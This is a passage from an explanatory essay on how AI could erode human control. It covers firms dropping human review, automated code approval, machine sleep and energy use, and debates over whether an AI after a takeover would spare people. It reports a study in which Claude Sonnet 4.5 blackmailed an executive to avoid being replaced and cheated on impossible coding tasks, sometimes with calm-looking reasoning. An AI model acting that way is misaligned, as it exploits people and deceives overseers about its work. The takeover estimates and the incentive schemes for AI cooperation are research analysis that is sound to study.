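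*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ × (1.08 / 1.05)ᵗ

Starting with 1% of the market, the fully automated firms would need about 163 years to reach half of it. By then, the firms with human review would have grown about 2,800-fold. They would have been outcompeted only in the weaker of Bostrom's two senses, in which a group keeps its numbers but its share of the total shrinks. In the stronger sense, the group runs out of resources and dies out.

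The pressure would be much stronger if the growth rates in the example were monthly, because the automated firms would then reach half the market in under 14 years. Hendrycks stresses that AI generations could be far shorter than human ones. Firms also copy successful rivals long before going bankrupt themselves, so a practice can spread much faster than the firms that started it.

But competition can also favour firms that keep human review. If unreviewed mistakes destroyed 4% of the automated firms each year, those firms as a group would grow by only 3.7%, and the firms with human review would gain on them. Competition therefore removes human judgement where the delays it causes lose more than its corrections save. That may be the case for approving small loans but not for running a nuclear power station.

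### Owners, voters and customers

Caplan objects that the biological humans in Hanson's scenario aren't marginalised. He says that if subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, we would call them fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge", even if none of them ran a company. On this view, people who own machines are like shareholders, who can choose to have human managers or slower growth.

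Hanson answered in the comments by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies today. A shareholder who can't follow what a firm does can still sell, but selling changes little if every firm works the same way.

People would also have to keep their property. Hanson thinks ems would hesitate to rob people, much as we don't rob pensioners, because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone's property. Caplan replies that ems think so fast that they would experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40% per human year. This calculation assumes the risk is the same for every generation, but a legal system that had lasted a hundred generations might be more secure than a new one. Caplan thinks docile ems would pose no serious threat.

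Voters can restrain this competition through laws, which a single firm can't do alone. A bank that keeps its loan officers loses customers to faster banks, but a law requiring a person to approve every loan would slow every bank equally. Current rules often favor replacing people, because employing a person brings taxes and safety duties that using an AI system doesn't. Hendrycks recommends regulation, limits on what AI agents may do, and institutions that reward cooperation. Bostrom thought that preventing his worst scenarios might take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power, because any group that escaped the rules could outgrow the rest.

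That makes regulation more promising within a country than between rival states. A bank that falls behind loses market share, but a country whose army waits for human approval may fear losing a war.

Customers' preference for people may keep athletes in work, but it would do less to keep people in charge of decisions. Someone who wants a human waiter may not care whether software orders the restaurant's food. The preference also helps only if customers have money to spend.

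### Who still checks the code

Software development provides unusually good evidence of whether people are taking less part in decisions, because its records show who approved each change. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally read before adding them to the product.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, with a control group of developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase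 to AI, though developers chose for themselves when to start using it.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and people reviewed roughly 211 of them, up from 89. This is relative disempowerment on a small scale, because human reviewers were doing more than twice as much as before, yet the number of changes that no other person had looked at rose from about 11 to 99.

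For the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, which suggests that human review declined because of the volume of code. That could happen without anyone deciding that human reviewers were inefficient. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes without a person.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, because the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use. People lost control of many individual changes, but they were far from losing control of the company, because its managers could still bring back compulsory human review.

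Evidence from public code projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among the paper's "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

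*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, they may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

### Faster coding, but few extra releases

If human review slows everything down, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all the types of tool studied, including autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved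 sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. For a single stage of production in which both inputs have equal weight (a simplification), it implies

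Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, X is AI-written code and H is human checking, all set to 1 at the start.

| AI-written code | Human checking | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a fixed amount of human checking, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. This makes the people who check it valuable and gives good reason to doubt that firms could drop them immediately. The last row shows why firms will keep trying to replace them. Once AI has doubled the amount of code, a firm that also doubles its checking capacity raises its output from 1.21 to 2. If a machine can check code well enough, checking becomes the most profitable remaining step to automate, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already started automating it.

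### Young workers' jobs

Employment figures can show whether people are losing work, but not whether those who keep their jobs still make the decisions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI, although they cite estimates that nearly half of American workers had adopted it. Total employment in the sample had grown about 6% since November 2022, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

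Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left their employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

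Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Rising interest rates could also explain the gap, but it kept widening long after rates peaked. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. Brookings says research on AI and the labour market is still at a very early stage.

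If the decline in hiring continues, it could eventually affect decisions too. Experienced programmers are best able to check the code AI writes, and they start out as junior programmers. A firm that saves money by not hiring beginners may have nobody left in ten years who can tell whether the automated reviewer is right.

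## Whether sleep, food and emotion are wasted time

People who fear machines that never tire and people who hope to buy them tend to assume that the hours we spend asleep, eating or upset produce nothing. The first two steps in the argument behind the popular fear depend on this assumption. If sleep, food and emotion are useful, a machine without them either does worse at something or needs a substitute, which also takes time and energy.

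### What sleep does for memory

A sleeping animal can't find food or notice a predator, so biologists expect sleep to bring some benefit that outweighs the risk. Even *Cassiopea* jellyfish, which have nerve cells but no central nervous system, seem to need it. According to the review *Looking back*, they pulse more slowly at night and respond less readily to stimuli. If researchers keep them awake for the last six hours of the night, they make up the lost sleep the next morning.

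Sleep's benefit to memory has the most evidence. On the standard account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores the day's events, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns from them more slowly during sleep. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place. The review *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep’s Function on Memory and Cognition* describes recordings in which these cells fired in a certain order while a rat explored, then fired in the same order while it slept. Neuroscientists call this replay, and it tends to happen during brief bursts of fast activity called ripples.

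In an experiment described in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, researchers used electrical pulses to interrupt hippocampal ripples in sleeping rats. These rats learned where the food was in a maze more slowly than rats that received pulses between ripples. Staying awake doesn't seem to be a good substitute for sleep. In *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023) found that rats kept awake after exploring a new maze had at least as many ripples as sleeping rats, but less replay.

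In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* (2023), Geva-Sagiv, Mankin and colleagues tested the account in people. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the evening, each patient learned 25 pairs of photographs, each showing a celebrity and their supposed pet. The patients took a memory test a few minutes later and another in the morning.

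Each patient did this on two nights, with different photographs. On one night they slept undisturbed. On the other, a computer monitored slow waves in the region around the hippocampus and sent short electrical pulses to another part of the brain about once every four seconds, in five-minute blocks.

In six patients, the pulses went to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and arrived during the phase of the slow waves when ripples are most common. All six recognised the photographs better after the night with the pulses than after the undisturbed one. If the pulses had made no difference, the chance of all six improving would have been 1 in 64. Three other patients received the same pulses without this timing, and none improved.

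So what people remembered in the morning depended on when particular parts of their brains were active during the night, which suggests that sleep is more than idle time. But the groups were very small, and the pulses didn't reliably help patients remember which animal belonged to which celebrity. Other ways of boosting sleep have failed to improve memory. In *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance*, Henin, Borges and colleagues (2019) played sounds to 12 healthy people during a nap. The sounds strengthened their slow waves but didn't improve their memory of a virtual-reality navigation task.

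### Sleep as upkeep

The evidence that sleep repairs the body is more contested. One popular theory is that sleep washes waste out of the brain. *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* tested this by tracking fluorescent molecules in the brains of mice, and found that sleeping mice cleared them much more slowly than waking ones.

DNA damage builds up during long periods of waking and falls during sleep in worms, zebrafish, mice and people, according to *Elevated DNA damage without signs of aging in the short-sleeping Mexican cavefish*. However, Mexican cavefish sleep very little and have more DNA damage without showing signs of ageing faster.

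Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, kept fruit flies awake overnight and examined the brain cells that make them sleep. The genes that became more active in these cells were almost all involved in how mitochondria work, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to turn food into usable energy. While a fly is awake, these cells take in more fuel than they use, and some of the surplus ends up as harmful molecules. The flies slept less when the researchers made the cells use up more of the fuel, and slept more when the researchers increased the surplus. The researchers suggest that sleep "may be an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism".

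If this is also true of people, a machine running on electricity will never have this kind of tiredness. But machines also have the problem of fitting new memories in among old ones, because that problem doesn't depend on breathing oxygen.

### How machines learn between jobs

Most language models can work all night, but they learn nothing lasting from the work. When developers finish training a model, they fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the current conversation but can't form new memories.

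Developers could keep updating the weights, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Suppose a model that knows French trains only on Korean. Each update reduces its mistakes in Korean but can also increase its mistakes in French, because both languages use the same weights. One remedy, which engineers also call replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. If half of the examples are French, any damage to the model's French raises its total error and later updates correct the damage, but the model spends half its training on a language it already knew.

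Behrouz and colleagues give their model a two-stage "sleep". In the first stage, the model copies recently learned information from its fast-changing parts to newly activated, slow-changing parts. In the second, which they call dreaming, it writes its own practice material and learns to produce the kind that improves its performance. They tested whether the model could answer questions about passages it had studied but no longer had access to.

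| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the practice material. SEAL, which also has a model write its own material, did nearly as well without the rest of the sleep procedure. The results are therefore good evidence that a model benefits from time spent practising, but weaker evidence that copying the stages of human sleep helps.

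In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), Lee, McLeish and colleagues studied models that can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Before clearing the text, their model stops taking input and processes that text several times, updating a small set of weights that serve as memory. In one test, the model had to work out how a row of 0s and 1s would change over 32 steps after the row was no longer visible. It got about 10% of the answers right with one pass and more than 30% with three or four. The extra passes didn't slow down its answers, but training time increased roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

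A system can also use the time between questions to prepare for the next one. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), models that worked through material in advance could often answer as accurately with less computation when a question arrived. At some computing budgets, though, a model that did all its thinking after the question arrived did slightly better.

### A machine that gets tired

If a designer gave a machine a drive to be efficient, would it regard rest as waste? Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, designed a framework for machines of this kind and ended up including rest. Their machine has limited energy, time and input, and is motivated to get better at using all three. It divides its activity into three modes:

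- **Work:** it uses what it already knows to achieve its users' goals, and saves surprising events for later.
- **Play:** when it has no goals left to pursue, it explores out of curiosity, with a person supervising.
- **Dream:** when nobody can supervise it, for instance because its user has gone to bed, it disconnects from the outside world. It works through the events it saved and rewrites reliable skills so that they run faster.

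A machine that receives more information than it can process while working has to store the rest, and eventually it runs out of room. Steunebrink and colleagues call such a machine "tired". The need to dream comes from limited memory and computing power, so it would arise even in a machine with no body.

But a machine, unlike a person, could dream while it works if its owner added hardware, or a copy could serve customers while the original dreams. Steunebrink and colleagues warn that copies would be hard to keep synchronised, because each would keep learning different things. Even so, the service might never have to close. The popular claim that machines don't sleep is therefore roughly right about availability, but not about the total work needed to keep a machine learning.

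### The food it takes to train a human

In February 2026, an interviewer at a summit in India asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the electricity his company's chatbot, ChatGPT, needs. Altman called the concern fair and said the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He added that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting about 20 years of life, all the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

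Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that some of the audience laughed. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* quotes social media reactions that called the remarks "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman". Altman was defending data centres and didn't suggest that there should be fewer people. His critics objected to measuring a childhood by the energy it uses.

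Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy an AI system uses once it has been trained, and that AI had "probably" caught up by this measure. As a rough check, a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a resting body on about 100. In June 2025, Altman claimed that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. That much energy would run a brain for about 61 seconds or a whole resting body for about 12.

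The figure is a company's claim about its own product, made before OpenAI released GPT-5. Harder tasks use more electricity. Gizmodo blames the shortage of better figures on a lack of disclosure rules and the industry's non-disclosure agreements.

Suppose a person takes five minutes to write an answer as good as the machine's and, after a 20-year upbringing, spends 1,800 hours a year for 40 years writing only such answers. Suppose training the machine takes 50 gigawatt-hours, an invented figure.

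| What we count | Person, watt-hours per answer | Machine, watt-hours per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The brain while answering | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| The whole body while answering | 8.3 | 0.34 |
| All food eaten during the working years | 41 | 0.34 |
| Upbringing and training too, if the machine gives 100 million answers | 61 | 500 |
| Upbringing and training too, if the machine gives a trillion answers | 61 | 0.39 |

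The machine uses less energy than the person in every comparison except the one in which it has too few users to spread out the energy used in training. A widely used chatbot is probably closer to the last row. But the machine's advantage on a single answer depends on the task. If a difficult answer took the machine 25 queries' worth of electricity and still took the person five minutes, the machine would use slightly more energy than the person's whole body. The table leaves out the energy used to make chips, fertiliser and tractors.

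Altman's point about evolution doesn't favour either people or machines, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If the food our ancestors ate counts towards the energy needed to produce a person's answer, it also counts towards the energy needed to produce a model's.

The larger problem is with the energy counted for the person. A company trains a model only to get answers from it, but hardly anyone raises a child for that reason. The same 20 years of meals also produce a friend, a voter, perhaps a parent, and someone who enjoys being alive. Accountants have a similar difficulty with sheep, which produce wool and meat from the same grass, because they can't calculate how much of the grass belongs to the wool. Counting all the energy of a childhood as energy used for answers assumes that the rest of the person's life is worth nothing.

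Giving the question to the machine saves the person almost no energy, because a brain uses nearly as much power at rest as when it is working hard. The person still needs to eat, so total energy use goes up by 0.34 watt-hours.

That distinction matters for the fear of elimination. Employers mostly don't pay for their workers' food directly, although wages have to cover it. But if a machine indifferent to people controlled the farmland, growing their food would take up land it could use for something else. Barnett's forecast about wages also relies on machines getting more work than people out of the same energy, partly because people tire. The figures above suggest that he could well be right about many short written answers, but they don't show that the food people eat is wasted.

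### Emotion as an interruption

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that emotion has a practical function, which is to interrupt whatever the mind is doing and replace its current goal with a more urgent one. A mind with many goals can pursue only a few at a time, so it has to work through them in order. But something urgent can come up before it finishes. Someone thinking about a chess problem while crossing a road, for example, needs to drop the problem when a lorry sounds its horn.

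Computers already have something like this. When a laptop's battery is nearly empty, a signal interrupts the running programs so that the machine can save its work. On Simon's account, any machine with several goals, limited attention and a changing environment needs a way to interrupt itself. It needn't feel anything when this happens. Like fear in people, the mechanism can go wrong by interrupting too often or by failing to interrupt when it should.

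The best-known experiment on whether people decide worse without emotion is a card game. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues asked people to choose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but after penalties a player lost an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card, and after penalties a player gained an average of $250 over ten cards. Most healthy people gradually moved to the better decks. Patients with damage low in the middle of the prefrontal cortex kept choosing the worse ones, although their general intelligence was intact.

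In a 1997 follow-up, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such response. Damasio took this as evidence that bodily feelings steer us away from bad options before we know why they are bad.

Later experiments weakened that interpretation. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. The players' feelings might therefore have followed this knowledge instead of substituting for it.

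Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making*, pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to reverse their first impression. When they rearranged the cards so that losses appeared early, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble changing their minds rather than lacked a gut feeling. The card game is weak evidence that good decisions require emotion, even in people.

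### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Today's language models make it harder to assume that a machine has no feelings, because they learn from text written by people who do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this influence in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, and recorded the activity inside the network as it processed them. They averaged the activity over the stories about each emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared in other text, and could add it to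 the network's activity or subtract it while the model was working, which they call steering.

The emotion patterns responded to more than individual words. For example, when a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the patterns differed between safe and dangerous doses, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

Steering also changed what the model did. In one test, the model plays an assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

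| Change to the model's activity | How often it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm", or less "desperate" | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model for this test because the finished one too often recognised that it was being tested. They found a similar effect in programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The model's cheating rate rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" pattern to about 70% when they added it. In one case it cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning, so a model's calm tone is poor evidence of what is driving its behaviour.

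Some results suggest that removing these patterns would not simply improve a model's performance. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the "nervous" pattern, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. Strongly increasing "angry" made it reveal the affair to the whole company, which threw away its leverage. Increasing "loving" made it more willing to agree with a user's delusions, while reducing it made the model harsher. The "desperate" pattern also became active when the model detected that it had used much of its text allowance with work still to do. That looks a little like Simon's signal of urgency, but the study didn't test whether it helped the model finish the work.

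The study doesn't show that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave that question open. The same patterns appear whether it is the user, a character in a story or the assistant who is frightened. The patterns also follow the text being processed at that moment, while a person who has had terrible news stays sad through a cheerful sentence. The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and is driven by these patterns.

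Critics think even this term claims too much. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the detection part of the study on other text, representing each word by a list of numbers that stays the same in every context. This simple method also identified emotions, even in text that never named them, because writing about despair tends to include words such as "arrest". So detecting a pattern is weak evidence that a model has a concept of despair. The criticism doesn't extend to the steering results, which concern behavior such as blackmail, because fixed lists of numbers don't produce behavior.

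Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that emotion does more than change what someone says. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. But Claude performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each word or part of a word, whichever pattern is active. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model has emotions if researchers found lasting changes of this kind in it.

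Their objection is strongest for a single step of the calculation. A model that reasons in writing can take more or fewer steps, and in some of the steered transcripts it rushes or repeatedly interrupts itself. Researchers could measure whether the patterns have that effect without steering.

### Needs that do no work

The usefulness of sleep or fear protects people less than it might seem to. If workers would forget their training without sleep, their employer has a reason to let them sleep, but no reason to hire them over a machine that can consolidate its memories on a spare computer. If sleep matters only because it improves a person's work the next day, it no longer matters once someone or something else does that work.

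Efficiency depends on the end someone has chosen, so time spent on sleep, food and emotion is wasted only for someone who wants something else from it. If a pill could replace sleep with no effect on memory or health, many people would take it, but some would still want to lie in on Sundays. A nutrient drink can already provide most of the nutrition of a family dinner in a minute, but few families would regard the rest of the hour at the table as lost. Many mourners would refuse a drug that ended their grief within hours, even though grief doesn't bring anyone back.

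Some needs aren't worth keeping for their own sake. Most people would be glad to lose insomnia, hunger and panic attacks, which also come with having a body. Each person should judge which parts of their own needs are worth keeping, and that person's usefulness to others doesn't settle the question. A machine that cared about people would see eating together as part of the purpose of a family dinner, while an indifferent one could understand exactly why the family wanted to eat together and still count only the hour and the food used.

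## What sparing people would cost, and whether a machine would pay it

A machine that could collect all of the Sun's light would lose less than a billionth of it by letting the Earth keep its share. Optimists and pessimists mostly accept this figure but disagree about whether a machine with other goals would give up even that much.

### The price in sunlight

Light from the Sun spreads over a sphere, and the Earth blocks a small disc of it. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, its share is

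πR² / 4πd² = ¼ × (R/d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky compares leaving a gap this size in a shell of solar collectors to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He also gives a much smaller figure, the 800 gigawatts that 8 billion human bodies use at about 100 watts each. Sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance, or about 174,000 terawatts for the whole planet, which is roughly 217,000 times what our bodies use.

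Feeding everyone takes about a thousand times more sunlight than 800 gigawatts, though, because over a year a wheat field turns very roughly a thousandth of the sunlight it receives into energy that people can eat.

Keeping the climate habitable takes even more. The Earth's temperature holds steady when the planet gives off heat as fast as it absorbs sunlight, and the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A tenth less sunlight would therefore cool the surface by 7 or 8°C, and growing ice sheets would then cool it further by reflecting more light.

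| What the machine leaves | Power, terawatts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of a $170 billion fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy people's bodies use | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Sunlight on enough wheat to feed them | 800 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 36 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |

A machine could get closer to the first row by keeping people in heated shelters and making their food in factories. They would be alive but would have lost the land, the oceans and any say in how they lived.

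The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the machine would lose more by slowing its industry enough to keep people alive than by leaving them sunlight. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so a delay would permanently lose some resources, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the total.

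### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky argues that a machine with no interest in people wouldn't give up even this much. Arnault could afford almost anything that costs $77, but he buys only what he wants. His whole fortune would cover about 2.2 billion purchases at that price, and there are far more possible things to buy than that. The size of the Solar System therefore doesn't protect people unless the machine has some reason to favour them. Yudkowsky adds that if engineers could give it such a reason, people wouldn't need the Solar System to be large.

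Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, has argued at length with Soares about this in online comments. He estimates that sparing people would take between a trillionth and a billionth of a machine's resources. He thinks even a trace of concern for people would then be enough for the machine to spare them, and that we have little reason to be confident it would have none. For humanity today, a trillionth would be about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

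Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent species we have seen, use more than a millionth of their resources to protect weaker creatures. A mind with many mixed preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Language models also learn from text by people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for treating people well. He accepts that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

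Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from mixed preferences. If training gives a machine a hundred preferences, he expects at least one to be open-ended, so that the machine could always satisfy it a little more with more energy. Both could be right. A machine might want all the sunlight and also care slightly about people, and the outcome would depend on how strong each preference was. Our treatment of animals isn't very reassuring, because we spend far more on eating them than on protecting them.

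### Soares's reply

Soares agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if a machine devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and that most of them would not keep us as we are. He doubts that even people have the kind of concern Christiano describes. If we met a young alien species, he suspects we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. A machine might likewise use the tiny share of resources it set aside for helping people on something it liked slightly better, such as improved versions of them.

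Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help some creatures would notice if the creatures hated the help, and would then try something else. They could also leave the creatures alone. He thinks a machine wouldn't need a perfect theory of what people want to avoid killing them.

Christiano's argument is stronger on killing, because almost anything we would recognise as respect for people's wishes includes not killing them. Soares's is stronger on control, because a machine could keep everyone alive while deciding how they should live. Soares said the exchange had made this outcome seem somewhat more likely to him.

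### A fixed price or a fixed share

Even a machine that cared about people might not spare them if it valued their survival at a fixed amount. Suppose sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy of 100 billion stars, out of a billion galaxies the machine could reach. If it valued people's survival as much as 1,000 stars, it would take the galaxy. The galaxy is only a billionth of what the machine could have, but it would be worth 100 million times as much to the machine as people's survival.

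Now suppose the machine gives people a share of its budget, with the utility function

U = (1 − s) × ln(x) + s × ln(y)

where x is what it spends on its own projects, y is what it leaves for people, and ln is the natural logarithm. It does best by leaving people a share s of everything it has, however rich it gets. If s is a millionth, it leaves them 1,000 galaxies, far more than they need.

When a reader raised this objection in the comments on Greenblatt's post, Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to devote a share of one's resources. He agreed that a machine that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people, but he thought even fairly strict utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader thought fixed shares made sense for people, and for minds whose parts bargain with one another, but not for a typical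 system trained by rewards. Nobody has yet shown which kind of concern training would produce in a superintelligence, and whether it spares people could depend entirely on this.

### How many people would die

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares hadn't tried to work out a number, but he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his view that people would die because a machine's concern would take the wrong form.

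Greenblatt explains his estimate in more detail. He puts the chance that the machine would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that such a motive would be too weak at 20%. This leaves a chance of about 70% that the motive exists and is enough. It could fail for several reasons:

- **Impatience:** if the machine discounted the future by 10% a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8% of everything it valued, far more than a millionth.
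- **Competition:** if several AIs were racing to expand, any that slowed down to protect people might lose much of its share to the others.
- **Neglect:** sparing people might be such a low priority that the machine never got round to it.

He then adds up the different ways people could die after a takeover.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
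| A machine that actively wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

He expects about half of all people to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He counts it as death if a machine rewires people's personalities without their consent.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort, and he later became slightly more pessimistic. In the comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, to about 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that a machine would care enough about people for their own sake to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. Much of his remaining optimism depends on distant civilisations that might reward the machine for keeping people alive. Nobody has detected one,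 so this is a weak reason to expect people to survive.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he thinks people would probably fight back if growing industry were killing them.

### When a fight is a bad bet

The estimates so far mostly concern whether a machine would give something up to spare people. If it could lose a fight with them, it might also leave them alone out of self-interest, depending on how much it valued extra resources.

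Suppose a machine can live peacefully with people and keep 10 units of resources, or fight them with a 50% chance of getting 1,000 units and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If its utility is linear, every unit is worth the same. If its utility has diminishing returns, as in the function w/(w + 1), where w is the number of units, each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

| Utility of w units | Peace | Fight | Chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile |
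|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10 | 500 | 1% |
| w/(w + 1) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 91% |

The linear machine would fight even with a 2% chance of winning, but the machine with diminishing returns wouldn't fight unless it was very likely to win, because it already has most of what it wants.

Once the second machine has 1,000 units, another one adds only about a millionth to its utility. It would give that unit up if it cared even slightly about people, or if taking the unit carried a slight risk. But diminishing returns only reduce what the machine loses by sparing people. They don't give it a reason to spare them, so if it cared nothing for people and could take their unit with no risk, it would still take it.

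### Paying a machine not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have steeply diminishing returns, then paying them to cooperate. Its authors, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, suggest the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. The function never goes above 1, so even the whole universe is worth less than 1 to the system. They use an α of 0.01 as an example.

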